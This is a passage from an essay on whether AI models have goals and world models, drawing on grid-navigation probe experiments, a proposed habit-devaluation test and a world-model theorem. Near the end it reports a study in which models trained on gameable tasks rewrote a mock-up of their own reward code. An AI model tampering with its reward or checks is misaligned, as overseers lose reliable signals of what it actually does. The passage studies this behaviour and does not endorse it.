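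When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction in the prompt.

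Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small networks trained to read specific information from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning. It placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares on average, but it was poor at identifying walls. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 per cent were correct on the map the probe recovered. They take this as evidence that many errors came from the model's imprecise map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

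Some of that agreement could be luck, since in an open area two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The model's moves also agreed more with the real grid (87 per cent) than with the recovered map (about 83 per cent). Arghal and colleagues think the gap arose because they had reduced a blurred position to a single square, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares.

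Another probe used the model's activations to predict its upcoming moves, as a test for plans. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it was right only 42 per cent of the time, but these earlier activations gave better predictions for sequences of five moves or more. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because someone crossing a grid often makes the same move several times in a row.

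It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes read. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed its moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes worked had no effect. A represented goal has to guide action, so the evidence that the model has one is weaker than the evidence for the FC2 cells that steer walking flies.

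### A devaluation test for machines

An experimenter could instead make the outcome worthless, as with rats, and see what the machine does. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) designed such a test in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour. One theory is that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have trouble connecting actions with their outcomes, and the other is that their habits are too strong.

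The machine first learns by reward which response to make to each cue. One copy gets brief training, and an identical copy gets much more. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the machine that the outcome is now worthless. The final test gives no feedback, as in the experiments with rats.

If overtraining creates habits, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome, and it should still store which response earned which outcome. Silencing the internal pathway from cue to response should then make it sensitive to the outcome again. If the responding instead comes from a fault in what the machine has learned about outcomes, both copies should keep responding, and silencing the pathway shouldn't restore that sensitivity. Silencing is possible only if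 the experimenter can find such a pathway and separate it from the rest of the network.

Language models need a control that rats don't, because they may have read a good deal about how people and animals behave in these experiments. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add an untrained copy of the model that only reads a description of the training. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the result could come from the description alone.

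Schulz and Scheuber propose this test and predict its outcomes, but they report no results. For a simple learner, we can work out the result in advance. A program that relies on stored values will keep responding, and one that looks up what each outcome is now worth will stop. We would learn more from testing a language model, since nobody wrote either method into it. It seems better to change the reward without telling the model, because a model that is told the outcome is worthless may stop only because it treats the statement as a cue to stop.

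### General agents and world models

Many explanations of animal behaviour that rely on stored values or simple rules do not require the animal to have a model of the world. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have such a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The proof concerns an agent that receives a goal, such as reaching one place and then another, and chooses its actions accordingly. Its surroundings have a finite number of states, all of which it can observe and reach, and they change according to fixed probabilities.

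The proof shows how to extract those probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, a robot might be in a room where pulling a loop opens a hatch 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter lets it choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls, having the hatch open more than *r* times or having it open at most *r* times. If *r* is 10, a competent robot chooses "more than 10", and if *r* is 60, it chooses "at most 60". A perfect robot switches at 30, which reveals the probability of 0.3. The experimenter can reconstruct how the whole environment works by offering such choices for every action in every state.

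A real agent will be imperfect. Suppose that, for any goal with up to *n* steps, it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some result is *P*, the error in the experimenter's estimate is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* at 0.3 and *δ* at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle 11 steps and 0.07 for one that can handle 101. When Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on simulated agents that failed completely at some goals, it still recovered a fairly accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents than the original proof required.

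The theorem doesn't rule out a stored-value account of Cat 12, because the cat learned only one way out of one box. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model of its environment, since it only has to know which action is best. But anyone who explains a very flexible animal or machine by stored values alone has to accept that it also contains a good deal of information about what its actions lead to.

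The agent need not use that information to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an answer is not planning. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the model exists, not what the agent does with it.

### Whose goal it is

These agents also receive every goal from someone else, as does a language model whose prompt tells it to reach a square on a grid. The model's goal lasts only as long as the prompt text does. Schulz and Scheuber point out that starting a new conversation removes anything in the text but leaves anything in the weights.

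Training can give a system a tendency that persists from one conversation to the next. The attraction to useless keys may be one such tendency, though it could be closer to a habit than a goal. Schulz and Scheuber describe a more striking case, in which Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the task. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. Blocking the usual action could help distinguish a trained goal from a habit, as it could in animals.

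Even a tendency in the weights may belong to a character the model has learned to play. Training by reward can strengthen such a character, and researchers found that a model rewarded for giving bad advice mentioned such characters more often in its reasoning. One test is to remove the internal feature that corresponds to the character. If the behaviour disappears, it would be misleading to say that the model has the goal regardless of which character it plays.

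Whether a trained goal could be the system's own depends on what one thinks makes an animal's goals its own. Trainers choose what to reward, much as breeders chose what pointer dogs should do. Someone who thinks an animal's standards come from selection therefore has some reason to treat a trained network the same way. Someone who thinks they come from self-maintenance will ask what happens to the system if it fails. GPT-OSS-20B lost nothing when it failed to reach a square, and its weights did not change.
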